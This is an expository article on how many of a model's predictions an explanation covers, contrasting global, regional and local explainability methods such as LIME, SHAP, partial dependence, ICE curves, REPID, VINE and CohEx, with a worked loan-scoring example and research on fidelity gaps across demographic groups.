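# Representativeness of explanations: how many of a model's predictions an explanation covers

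## What it means for an explanation to be representative

The representativeness of an explanation is how many of a model's predictions it accounts for. A machine-learning model turns inputs into predictions by a procedure fitted to data. This procedure is often too large for anyone to read, so researchers describe the model's behaviour in simpler terms. Some descriptions hold for every prediction and others for only one. A reader who mistakes a description of one prediction for a description of the model will be wrong about many of the other predictions.

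A *case* (often called an "instance" in the literature) is one input to the model together with the model's prediction for it. For a model of tabular data, a case might be one patient's row in a hospital's records and the forecast that the patient will return within a month. For a text classifier, it might be a film review and the label "positive", and for a large language model, a prompt and the answer. The *population* is the set or distribution of cases that the explanation is meant to inform people about. Anyone who claims that an explanation is representative has to specify the population, because the same explanation can account for most cases in one population and few in another. For example, *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines a measure of whether cases that share the property cited in an explanation also share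 the prediction being explained. The measure's value depends on the distribution of cases that the model receives in use.

Many explanations are *surrogates*, simple models such as short decision trees or linear formulas, fitted to imitate a complex model. Another common kind is the *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to a prediction.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, builds a surrogate around one case. It makes altered versions of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear formula with few non-zero weights to the results, counting the versions closest to the original most. The user gets a short list of features with weights, but is not told how far from the original input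 those weights remain accurate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) acknowledged this gap in *Nothing Else Matters*, where they show a LIME explanation for a person whom a model expects to earn less than $50,000 and note that it is unclear whether its lessons apply to anyone else.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a feature attribution method. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for the case and its average prediction. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) explains why an older method also computes Shapley values. Hiding one feature at a time and measuring how the prediction changes fails when features can substitute for each other. Suppose a model outputs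 1 if at least one of two fair coins shows heads and 0 otherwise, and both show heads. Hiding either coin leaves the output at 1, so each coin would get a contribution of zero. The Shapley value instead averages a coin's contribution over the orders in which the coins can be revealed. The first coin revealed raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each coin gets 1/8. With *a* features there are 2^*a* subsets to evaluate, so programs usually estimate the values by sampling.

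### Where the term comes from

In *Perturbation-Based Explanations of Prediction Models*, Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) list representativeness among the properties of individual explanations. Molnar restates it as the number of instances that an explanation covers in *Properties of Explanations*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning. He gives the examples of linear regression weights, which cover the entire model, and Shapley values, which cover one prediction.

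The same model can have some explanations that cover all its predictions and others that cover only one. For example, a linear formula might add $3,000 to the price of a house for every square metre. That weight applies to every house the formula prices. The Shapley value of floor area, however, is +$60,000 for a house 20 square metres larger than average and −$30,000 for a house 10 square metres smaller than average. Both values are correct, but a reader can't apply either to a third house without already knowing that the formula is linear.

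Molnar gives no formula for representativeness, and he warns that it is not clear how to measure every property on the list. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, also lists representativeness among the criteria for automatic evaluation. He describes it as whether an explanation covers enough learning examples, but does not say how many are enough. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (2024) calls the same idea completeness, and counts one explanation as more complete than another if it explains the model's application to more instances. The paper distinguishes this from unification, where the same amount of theoretical content explains more observations. Unification is probably closer to what people want when they ask for a representative explanation, since anyone can make an explanation more complete by making it longer.

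### The whole model, a part of it, one case

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) uses the standard terms *global* and *local*. A global explanation covers the model and its logic as a whole, while a local explanation covers an individual prediction, such as why the model classified a particular picture as a car. A *regional* explanation falls between the two and covers a defined part of the population, such as all patients over 70. Other authors call this a partial, cohort or group explanation. Robnik-Šikonja notes that a model-level explanation is usually an aggregate of many explanations of single cases.

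Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give a definition that handles all of this at once, by making every explanation relative to a region of inputs. Let *f* be the complex model, *T* a candidate from some class of simple models, and *A* a region of the input space. Let L(T, f, A) measure how badly *T* imitates *f* on *A*, and let Ω(T) measure how complicated *T* is, say by its number of rules. Then *T* is an explanation of *f* on *A* if two conditions hold:

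- L(T, f, A) is within a small margin ε of the lowest error that any model in the class can reach on *A*;
- Ω(T) is no greater than a fixed limit κ.

For a global explanation, *A* is the entire region of the input space that matters for the task. For a local explanation, *A* is a ball of radius *r* around the case being explained. *A* can also be a group such as "patients over 70", so regional explanations need no separate definition.

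Under this definition, a local explanation also has an extent, the ball of radius *r*, and someone has to choose *r*. Two people can therefore read the same list of LIME weights correctly and still disagree about how far it applies.

The error condition is also relative. A surrogate passes if it does nearly as well as the best surrogate in its class, so if every short decision tree imitates *f* badly on *A*, the best of them still meets the formal test. Fossemò and colleagues clearly intend a close imitation, since they require high fidelity when they explain the condition in words. But counting the cases for which an explanation is right requires an absolute standard. For a model that outputs numbers, the standard is a *tolerance*, the largest error at which the explanation still counts as right for a case.

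### Fidelity, stability and comprehensibility

*Fidelity* is how closely the predictions implied by an explanation match the model's own on some set of cases, which may be tiny. A formula from LIME can match the model exactly on the case it explains and fail on all others, while a decision tree that applies to the whole population may agree with the model on only 70% of it. Some definitions combine fidelity and representativeness. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) defines representativeness as whether explanations accurately reflect the model's behaviour across different instances, and adds that explanations of large language models should be consistent across diverse texts and not biased by a few outliers. Accuracy and coverage are both desirable, but using one word for them makes it hard to describe explanations that give up some of one for more of the other, as most do.

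*Stability* means that similar cases get similar explanations. Testing it involves generating an explanation for each of several neighbouring cases and comparing them, while testing representativeness involves applying a single explanation to other cases. Explanations can be stable without being representative. If a model's output is the square of its input, the slope changes gradually, so neighbouring cases get nearly the same slope as their explanation. Yet a straight line with any one of those slopes soon diverges from the curve. Similarly, a method that returned the same list of features for every case would be perfectly stable even if the list were wrong for nearly all of them.

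*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) nevertheless merges the two. It first defines an explanation as representative if it holds for many distinct but similar instances, but its final definition is about how similar the explanations of such instances are. It merges them because both concern the use of one explanation, or one style of explanation, for similar cases. That may be adequate for classifying user studies, but the final definition leaves out the number of cases. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) uses the word in another sense, calling an explanation representative if it persists for the same case when researchers remove a data point from the training set and retrain the model.

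*Comprehensibility* is how well people understand an explanation, which depends on who they are. It conflicts strongly with representativeness. A model's complete code and parameters account for every case without error, but if the model is large, nobody can follow them.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) groups almost all the properties that the literature defines with a formula into robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. Homogeneity is the closest to representativeness because it concerns whether a property such as fidelity has the same value across subgroups, but an explanation that is equally bad for every subgroup is still homogeneous.

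### Four quantities called coverage

When researchers do put a number on representativeness they usually call it coverage, and they use that word for at least four quantities.

*Claimed coverage* is the share of cases to which an explanation applies, whether or not it is correct for them. For an if-then rule, such as those the Anchors method produces, it is the share of cases that meet the rule's conditions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports a similar measure for image models, called individual coverage, which is the number of images to which an explanation applies divided by the number that show the behaviour under study. A few explanations had high individual coverage, while many applied to only a handful of images. A list of LIME weights has no explicit conditions, so readers judge for themselves where it applies and may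 overestimate its coverage. This fits the definition used by Ribeiro and colleagues, who define coverage as how often people *think* they can predict the model.

*Verified coverage* is the share of the population to which an explanation applies and on which it also meets a stated standard of fidelity. The link between the two runs through *precision*, which for a rule is the share of the cases meeting its conditions that get the rule's prediction:

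verified coverage = claimed coverage × precision

Suppose a rule applies to 20% of the population with a precision of 95%. Out of 1,000 cases, 200 meet its conditions, and the model makes the rule's prediction for 190 of those. Verified coverage is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, or 19%. A rule that applied to 38% of cases with a precision of 50% would also reach 19%, but it would be wrong about the model's prediction in half the cases it applied to. Verified coverage should therefore be reported together with precision and the share of cases the rule applies to.

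The multiplication is valid only if both factors refer to the same population. This is easy to get wrong, because Ribeiro and colleagues define precision over a sampling distribution that may depend on the case they are explaining. For a photograph of a zebra, they keep some patches and fill the rest from other pictures, producing images that they say "look nothing like real images". A precision of 95% on those composites is weak evidence of the share of real photographs for which the rule is right.

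A third usage describes the method rather than a single explanation. DFKI, a German research centre, defines coverage in its catalogue of explanation metrics as the fraction of inputs for which a method returns a valid result. What counts as valid depends on the method. LIME, for instance, can fit a dependable formula only if enough of its altered inputs fall in the class it is explaining, or in the opposite class. A method can have 100% coverage in this sense even if each of its explanations accounts for only one case. The same catalogue entry also lists the share of instances that at least one rule captures, which is claimed coverage for a set of rules, so "100% coverage" can mean either if the definition isn't given.

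The last usage counts the parts of the model that an explanation covers. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, represent a model as a graph of operations and attach to each part a claim, with evidence, about what it does. Structural coverage is complete when every node of the graph belongs to an explained part. But someone may know that one part computes a risk from age and another a risk from blood pressure without knowing whether the model adds or multiplies the two, so Merry and colleagues also require compositional coverage, an explanation of every such combination. If every claim were mathematically proven, an explanation that covered all the parts would also cover every case. Experimental evidence does not guarantee this, and they caution that unusual inputs might reveal behaviour that a claim missed.

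### A loan model as a running example

With an invented model, we can compute these quantities exactly. The population is a bank's 1,000 loan applicants, and the model scores each one from their income and type of employment. Income is standardised, so *x* = 0 is the average and *x* = 1 is one standard deviation above it. Among both salaried and self-employed applicants, *x* follows a standard normal distribution.

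| Group | Applicants | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 700 | 2*x* |
| Self-employed | 300 | −*x* |

A higher income therefore raises a salaried applicant's score and lowers a self-employed applicant's score. The example is unrealistic, but it gives the two groups opposite patterns that are easy to state.

The tolerance is 0.5, so an explanation is right for an applicant if the score it implies differs from the model's score by at most 0.5. A salaried applicant with *x* = 1 has a score of 2, so an explanation is right for that applicant if it implies a score between 1.5 and 2.5. A self-employed applicant with the same income has a score of −1, so the implied score must be between −1.5 and −0.5.

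## Explanations of the whole model and what averages hide

A global explanation is meant to describe every case in the population, so its claimed coverage is 100%. Its verified coverage can be much lower, because most global explanations are averages over cases that the model may treat differently. In the loan example, any single statement about how the bank's model uses income will be wrong about many of the 1,000 applicants.

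### Surrogates for the whole model

The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, which works through an example from car insurance pricing, lists three steps for fitting a surrogate to a whole model:

1. Train the complex model.
2. Choose a dataset and record the complex model's prediction for each row.
3. Fit the surrogate to those predictions instead of to the true outcomes.

*ReasonX* (2026) gives a version in a few lines of code, where a decision tree of depth 3 learns to predict the labels that a neural network gives the data. The tree makes each prediction with at most three yes-or-no tests, so a person can read all of it.

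When the model outputs numbers, the usual score for a surrogate is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared differences between surrogate and model) / (sum of squared differences between the model's predictions and their mean)

R² is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every prediction, and 0 if it does no better than giving every case the mean prediction.

Suppose the bank wants one line that predicts an applicant's score from income alone. The line with the smallest squared error passes through zero and has a slope of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. No applicant has this slope, since the true slopes are 2 for salaried applicants and −1 for self-employed ones. The mean squared error is 0.9² = 0.81 for salaried applicants and 2.1² = 4.41 for self-employed ones, or 1.89 overall. The scores have a variance of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, so R² is 1 − 1.89/3.1 = 0.39.

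The line is within the tolerance of 0.5 for salaried applicants whose income is within 0.56 standard deviations of the average, and for self-employed applicants within 0.24. That is 42% of the salaried and 19% of the self-employed, or about 35% of everyone. Two other explanations put this number in context:

| Implied score | R² | Right for salaried | Right for self-employed | Right for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
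| 0 for everyone | 0 | 20% | 38% | 25% |
| 1.1*x* (least squares) | 0.39 | 42% | 19% | 35% |
| 2*x* | 0.13 | 100% | 13% | 74% |

For self-employed applicants, the least-squares line does worse than ignoring income altogether. R² also ranks it above the line 2*x*, even though 2*x* is right about twice as many applicants. This is because squared error penalises large misses heavily, and 2*x* makes some very large errors among the self-employed. The least-squares line is a compromise that is right about few applicants in either group. Coverage, unlike R², also depends on the tolerance. At a tolerance of 1, the least-squares line would be right for about 62% of applicants.

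The surrogate averages over the dataset chosen in step 2. If the bank had 300 salaried applicants and 700 self-employed ones, the slope would be 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.1, and a higher income would seem to lower the score slightly, even though the model was the same. *ShapShift* (2026) addresses this problem in a method for explaining why a model's average prediction changes between two populations. The method fits a surrogate tree, then measures the model's mean prediction in each leaf under each population. The tree can explain the part of the change that comes from cases moving between leaves. The rest comes from changes in the leaf averages, and the method reports it as the unexplained share. Ordinary surrogate trees often left so much unexplained that they were unusable, so the researchers optimised the tree for this comparison.

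R² can also be misleadingly high if researchers compute it on the cases they used to fit the surrogate. *SAILS* (2026) reports R² values of at least 0.999 for its surrogates on such cases, and warns that these can't detect overfitting. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a study of a simulator of human physiology, had a similar problem with a random forest (a collection of decision trees that average their answers). R² was between 0.993 and 0.99997 on the fitting data, and between 0.949 and 0.9998 when the researchers held out individual runs. The second range was still too high, because consecutive runs differed in only one of seven inputs, so a held-out run almost always had a very similar run in the fitting data. When the researchers held out whole sequences of runs instead, they found that the surrogate generalised unevenly across the simulator's outputs.

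Some models have no good simple surrogate. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, note that a decision tree may have to be intractably large to approximate a complex model well. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) adds that a global surrogate may average out distinct regimes, as the line 1.1*x* does with the two kinds of applicant.

A surrogate with a high R² may still miss the part of the model that someone cares about. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks and used R² to measure how linear each network was. Some surrogates imitated their network closely but did not reproduce its gain in accuracy over simpler models. In several cases they predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. If people use a neural network because it handles some difficult cases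 better, a surrogate that matches it on all the other cases doesn't explain why they use it.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

A *partial dependence* curve shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. To compute its height at a value *v*, someone sets the feature to *v* for every case in a dataset, leaves each case's other features as they are, and averages the model's predictions:

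PD(*v*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*v*, *c*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of cases and *c*ᵢ stands for the other features of case *i*. If all 1,000 loan applicants had income *v*, 700 would score 2*v* and 300 would score −*v*, so the average would be 1.1*v*. This is the same line as the surrogate's, because income has the same distribution in both groups.

Now suppose that only a third of the applicants were salaried. The average would be (1/3) × 2*v* + (2/3) × (−*v*) = 0 at every income. The curve would be flat, and a reader would conclude that income doesn't matter, even though the score depends only on income within each type of employment.

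In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) produced this effect with a fitted model. They generated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose by 5 for each unit increase in a feature, X₂, if another feature, X₃, was at least zero, and fell by 5 if X₃ was negative. X₃ was equally likely to be positive or negative. They then trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, on these cases. Its partial dependence curve for X₂ was nearly flat.

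To fix this, they proposed the *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot, which has one curve per case. Each curve shows how the model's prediction for that case would change if only the chosen feature changed. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE curves. In the simulated example, the ICE curves formed two clear sets, one rising and the other falling. In the loan example, the plot would have 700 lines with slope 2 and 300 with slope −1.

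Goldstein and colleagues examined a random forest that predicted median house prices in areas of Boston. The partial dependence curve for the average age of the homes was mostly flat, with a slight decline. To compare the curves for individual areas, they shifted them all to start at the same point. The predicted price rose with age in some areas and fell in others, and the cumulative differences reached about 14% of the range of prices. They also plotted the slope of each curve. The slopes were close to zero for every area below an age of about 60, so the flat average was a fair description there, but above 60 they diverged. When they coloured the curves by the number of rooms, home size appeared to explain the divergence, because the predicted price tended to rise with age in areas with larger homes and fall in areas with smaller ones.

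Britton (2019) points out in *VINE* that ICE curves cover each other up when there are many cases. Both ICE and partial dependence plots also use inputs that may be impossible, such as children who are six feet tall in a set of health records. The predictions for these inputs can be outlandish, yet they count towards the partial dependence average as much as realistic ones do. A partial dependence curve can therefore mislead by averaging over real cases that differ and by including cases that don't exist.

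ICE curves depend much less on the population than their average does. Adding more self-employed applicants would change the partial dependence curve, but each existing applicant's ICE curve would stay the same.

### Importance scores

An importance score reduces a feature's role to one number. Leo Breiman introduced *permutation importance* for random forests in 2001. The method shuffles one feature's values across the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. The score is normally an average over held-out data, so it depends on the mix of cases in that data.

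In the loan example, we can treat the model's original scores as the target. Shuffling income gives a mean squared error of 8 for salaried applicants and 2 for self-employed ones, or 6.2 overall. Shuffling the type of employment gives 3.78, so income seems clearly more important. But with 300 salaried and 700 self-employed applicants, the errors would be practically tied, at 3.8 for income and 3.78 for type of employment.

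The other common score is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average of a feature's SHAP values over all cases, ignoring minus signs. As in the coin example, the SHAP value of income averages its contribution over the two possible orders of learning the features. For a self-employed applicant with *x* = 1, learning income first moves the expected score from 0 to 1.1. Learning it after the type of employment moves the expected score from 0 to −1. The SHAP value of income is therefore (1.1 − 1)/2 = 0.05, and that of the type of employment is the remaining −1.05.

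For a salaried applicant with the same income, the values are 1.55 for income and 0.45 for employment. The mean absolute values over all 1,000 applicants are about 0.88 for income and 0.50 for employment, so a global ranking puts income first. This order is correct for all 700 salaried applicants but for none of the 300 self-employed ones.

The population affects a mean SHAP value in two ways, because it determines both which cases are averaged and the expectation each case is measured against. If there were 700 self-employed applicants instead of 300, the same self-employed person would have a SHAP value of −0.55 for income instead of +0.05, even though the person, the model and the score would be unchanged.

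Importance scores have an advantage over partial dependence because opposite effects can't cancel out in them. In the population with a flat partial dependence curve, income would still have a permutation importance of 4 and a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.53. Someone who compared these scores with the curve could see that the curve hides something. But the scores have no direction, so they can't show which applicants benefit from a higher income.

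Splitting a global model's SHAP values by group doesn't always reveal the differences between groups. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* compared two ways of finding the three most important inputs for each of six outputs in eight parts of its experiment. Splitting a single model's SHAP values by part gave nine distinct sets of inputs, while varying the inputs directly within each part gave 25. The two methods agreed on all three inputs in only 23 of 48 comparisons. The single model seems to have understated how much the parts differed.

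### When a global explanation is complete

The weights of a linear model, such as the $3,000 per square metre in the house price example, are a complete explanation because, together with the starting constant, they determine every prediction exactly, whatever the population. The mean absolute SHAP value of floor area depends on the population. It is $3,000 times the average distance from the mean floor area, so it would be zero in a street of identical houses.

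This extends to any *additive* model, which sums a separate curve for each feature. Goldstein and colleagues show that in such a model all the ICE curves for a feature have the same shape and differ only in height. Each partial dependence curve then correctly describes its feature's effect for every case. A case's prediction equals the model's mean prediction plus, for each feature, the difference between its curve at the case's value and that mean. A different population would move the curves up or down without changing their shape.

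A partial dependence curve alone doesn't show whether a model is additive. The curve can be flat because a feature does nothing or because it has opposite effects on two groups, so readers also need ICE curves or some other check on individual cases. The loan model isn't additive, because the effect of income depends on the type of employment. Two lines, one for each employment group, would explain it completely. Regional explanations use this kind of split.

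### Groups that the average fidelity misrepresents

In the loan example, an explanation that was right for 35% of applicants was right for only 19% of the self-employed. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested whether similar gaps occur with real data. They used four datasets to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, pass the bar exam, die in intensive care or reoffend, and trained a neural network and a logistic regression (a linear formula converted into a probability) on each. They explained single predictions with LIME and SHAP, and each whole model with two global surrogates, a small decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which sums one curve per feature. They used half of each dataset to train the models and 30% to train the explanations, and measured fidelity on a held-out 10%.

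The main measure was how far fidelity for the worst-served group fell below the average. For global surrogates, the gaps were largest when explaining the neural network that predicted bar exam results. The GAM matched the network's predictions 13.5 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than on average, and the tree 11.5 points less often. On the other three datasets, the gap was never more than 1.5 points. So a good average can hide a much worse explanation for some group, but in these experiments it usually didn't. LIME's largest gap was 21.4 points, also for the bar exam network.

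A group's fidelity can look close to the average because the group makes up most of the cases. When a tree imitated the logistic regression on the income data, fidelity was 4.5 points lower for one sex than for the other, but only 1.5 points below average. With two groups, the gap from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the cases, so the better-served sex must have made up about a third of the cases and the worse-served sex about two thirds. Balagopalan and colleagues also report that the worst-served group was not always the minority. This is evidence against the general claim that explanation quality is systematically lower for demographic minorities, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) takes from earlier work.

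Training the surrogate tree on equal numbers from each group did not reliably help, and in one case the gap grew substantially. This makes sense if one simple model can't describe both groups. In the loan example, equal numbers would give a line with slope 0.5, which still doesn't match either group's slope.

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, looked for causes of the fidelity gap between groups by training models on simulated data and explaining them with LIME. In one experiment they varied a feature's effect on the outcome in a disadvantaged group, from the same as in the other group to opposite and three times as strong. The fidelity gap grew as the groups diverged. It also grew when the training data lacked part of the disadvantaged group's range, and when the model lacked an important feature. These effects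 were stronger for neural networks than for linear models, probably because only the networks could learn the differences between groups.

Newer studies have found group differences in other settings. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of sentences about men and women, using six feature attribution methods and five language models. Of 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, method, measure and random seed, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the genders, and 54.8% showed one of considerable size. These percentages are hard to generalise because the model's task in two of the four datasets was to identify gender. There were fewer differences where gender mattered less to the task.

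In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) studied explanations that large language models wrote from SHAP values. They took 100 people with unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets. For each person, they gave five language models the three features with the largest absolute SHAP values and the person's other details. The language models made plausible but false statements about some feature values. These values were more common in some social groups than in others, so the false statements were too. Using a more faithful language model removed this difference. When the prompt included attributes such as sex or race, the language models also explained less to some groups or described them more negatively.

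Both studies tested explanations of single cases. They make it more plausible that fidelity gaps are widespread, but they don't replicate the results for global surrogates. The evidence here for those results is still the 2022 experiments.

It is also unclear how much harm the gaps in fidelity cause. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who relied on explained predictions, and estimated that unequal fidelity could lead to more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. But they based the officer's behaviour on user studies of a different task, and they acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions.

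### What global summaries are for

An average is the right answer to a question about the population, such as whether a model gives one group higher scores than another. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate misstates the difference in average prediction between two groups by exactly the difference between its mean errors in those groups. In the loan example, the errors of the line 1.1*x* average out to zero in both groups. An auditor who used the line would correctly conclude that salaried and self-employed applicants have the same average score, even though it reverses the effect of income on the score for every self-employed applicant.

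Explanations of the whole model are also useful for documentation, because nobody can read an explanation for each of a million predictions. A description with one chart per feature is short enough to publish, and people can compare it with the charts for the model's next version. Unless both sets of charts are computed on the same population, people may mistake a change in the applicants for a change in the model.

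A few local explanations are a poor substitute for an explanation of the whole model. Britton argues that a data scientist couldn't realistically debug a model by reading LIME explanations for 10 random rows out of 100,000. Local surrogates for different cases also have no common structure, whereas a single tree for the whole model gives consistent reasons for all its answers. Blanc and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps some of this benefit when the tree is too large to build. It computes only the branches a user requests, such as the first few layers or the path for one case.

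A global summary can also expose a pattern that no single case would. Britton recounts a well-known study of models that predicted patients' risk from pneumonia. One readable, rule-based model included the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Because doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, they had treated these patients aggressively, and fewer of them had died. A low predicted risk for one asthmatic patient wouldn't look suspicious, since many things can lower a patient's risk, but a rule that applied to all asthmatic patients was obviously wrong. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to treat first would have given these patients lower priority.

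## Explanations of a region or group of cases

The rule that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia is a regional explanation because it describes how a model treats one group of patients. In a regional explanation, Britton looks for an algorithm that finds and briefly describes a group the model treats alike, and for an account of what the model does with that group. He accepts explanations that have only one of these, but readers need both, because without the description they can't tell which cases the explanation applies to.

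People can also choose groups themselves, such as patients over 70. But the model may treat those patients no differently from everyone else, or treat some of them in opposite ways. Most of the methods below therefore use the model's behaviour to find the groups.

### Splitting cases by their effect curves

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, start from the ICE curves, which show how the prediction for each case changes with one feature. Their algorithm looks for groups of cases with similar curves:

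1. Compute one curve per case and subtract the curve's own mean, so that the curves differ only in shape.
2. At each value of the feature, square the distance between every curve and the average curve. The sum over all cases and values is the disagreement.
3. For every other feature and every possible cut-off, split the cases in two and add up the disagreement within the two parts.
4. Keep the split with the smallest sum, then repeat the search inside each part.
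5. Stop at a maximum number of levels, at a minimum number of cases per region, or when a split achieves less than a chosen fraction of the previous split's improvement.

Each final region gets its own average curve, and the splits that lead to it are its description.

In the loan example, every applicant's curve for income is a straight line with a slope of 2 or −1, and the average slope is 1.1. The variance of the slopes is 1.89, which is also the mean squared error of the line 1.1*x*. After the algorithm splits the applicants by type of employment, all the slopes within a region are equal, so the variance is 0 and the algorithm stops. The two resulting explanations, 2*x* for salaried applicants and −*x* for self-employed ones, are right for all 1,000 people, while the single line 2*x* was right for 74%.

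Splitting a fitted model's cases into regions usually leaves some disagreement within them. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio trained a random forest on 500 simulated cases in which one feature had a slope of −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other features. The first split removed 83.5% of the disagreement. Splitting both regions again brought the total to 97.5%, and the four resulting regions matched the way they had generated the data. They call this proportion R² because it compares the regional curves with the global curve, as ordinary R² compares a model with the mean.

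They also trained a random forest on data on 891 passengers of the *Titanic* and looked at the effect of age on predicted survival. The global curve falls until about age 20 and then flattens. In the regional curves, the fall is very steep for men in the middle and lower classes. Women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare have a high predicted chance of survival at any age, but the chance drops with age for women in the lower class who paid a low fare. Splitting the passengers into regions, with at most three levels of splits, gave an R² of 0.64, so over a third of the disagreement remained inside the regions. R² doesn't measure how many passengers the curves are wrong about, because it doesn't set how large an error must be to count as wrong.

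REPID finds a different set of regions for each feature it explains, so someone who wanted to understand five features might have to remember five ways of dividing up the population. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces a more general algorithm called GADGET, which adds up the disagreement for all the features of interest and looks for one set of regions that reduces the total. If those regions remove all the disagreement, the features have purely additive effects within each region, so their regional curves are correct for every case there.

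### Exceptions to the global pattern

Britton's method, VINE, also groups ICE curves, but in the opposite order. It first clusters curves with similar slopes, then looks for a single yes-or-no test that describes each cluster by separating its members from the rest. Finally, it merges clusters whose tests use the same feature and a similar cut-off.

VINE presents its clusters as exceptions to the partial dependence curve, which applies to all other cases. In Britton's example, a model of bicycle rentals, warm weather generally increases rentals but matters less on weekdays. This format suits readers who already know the global explanation. In the loan example, someone who has learned that the score is 2*x* can get everyone's score right by adding one exception, that the score is −*x* for self-employed applicants.

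However, the description may not match the cluster. A single test can't always separate a cluster from the remaining cases, so it sometimes includes cases with differently shaped curves and misses others that belong. The tests for different clusters can also overlap. Herbinger and colleagues ran VINE on their simulated example and got sensible groups when they asked for two clusters. When they asked for five, VINE merged them into three, two of which still mixed curves with clearly different shapes. REPID avoids this mismatch because it only forms groups that it can describe with splits, but this restriction means that cases with similar curves can end up in separate regions.

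Britton compared VINE with ordinary partial dependence plots by trying to predict the model's outputs using only the information in each visualisation. VINE did better on several datasets. This test is sensible because it measures how much someone could infer about the model from the explanation, although a calculation can use details that a person would overlook.

### Recomputing explanations inside each group

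A simple way to explain a group is to average the local explanations of its members. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *CohEx* that this brings in information from outside the group. LIME samples inputs around each case, some of which may fall outside the group, and SHAP compares each case with a background dataset normally drawn from the whole population. Two models that behave identically within a group can therefore get different explanations for that group.

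In the loan example, a self-employed applicant with *x* = 1 had a SHAP value of 0.05 for income because the calculation averaged over salaried applicants too. If we use only self-employed applicants, the value is −1. For a salaried applicant with the same income, using only salaried applicants changes the value from 1.55 to 2. Averaging the original values within each group would not give these numbers, however carefully we chose the groups.

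CohEx (from "cohort explanation") alternates between forming groups of cases and explaining them. It picks some cases at random as centres and assigns every other case to the nearest one. Then it recomputes the local explanations using only data from each group, averages them, and looks for better centres. It repeats these steps until the groups stop improving, then restarts several times from different random centres.

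Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with VINE and a version of REPID adapted to use the same local explanations as CohEx. In one small simulated task, a model classified patients by age and family history. LIME gave age the larger weight for almost every patient when it used the whole population. Only CohEx identified a group for which family history mattered more.

In another test, they randomly changed the model's behaviour outside a group and measured how much the group's explanation changed. On the bicycle data, the average change was 0.50 for CohEx, 2.53 for REPID and 3.60 for VINE. But CohEx's groups were much less stable. The agreement between groupings from repeated runs on the same data was only 44%, compared with 100% for REPID and 80% for VINE, on a scale where 100% means identical groups and 0% means no better than chance. Two analysts could therefore use CohEx on the same model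 and publish quite different groups, each with an explanation that suits it. Groups defined by distance to a centre are also harder to describe in words than groups defined by a few splits.

Recomputing SHAP values also matters for finding regions. Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on a simulated problem in which a feature's slope depended on up to three others. When they recomputed SHAP values after every split, GADGET split more than once in 87% of 30 runs on a gradient boosting model. Without recomputing, it did so in only 10%, because SHAP divides an interaction's effect among all the features involved, which makes complex interactions look small.

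### Leaving out a feature within clusters

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses groups of cases to score how important each feature is for each case. Its method, R-LOCO, builds on LOCO (leave out covariates), which measures how much worse predictions become without a feature. LOCO averages this loss over the population. R-LOCO instead lists each case's losses, one per feature, and clusters cases with similar lists. Every case in a cluster gets the cluster's average losses as its explanation.

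A proof about R-LOCO applies to piecewise linear models, which divide the inputs into box-shaped regions and use one linear formula in each. If a cluster lies entirely within one region, R-LOCO's scores for its members depend only on that region's formula. The proof covers features that don't help define the boundaries between regions. If a cluster includes cases from other regions, the bias grows in proportion to the share of those cases. For example, if 10% of a cluster comes from other regions, 10% of the losses in the average reflect other formulas.

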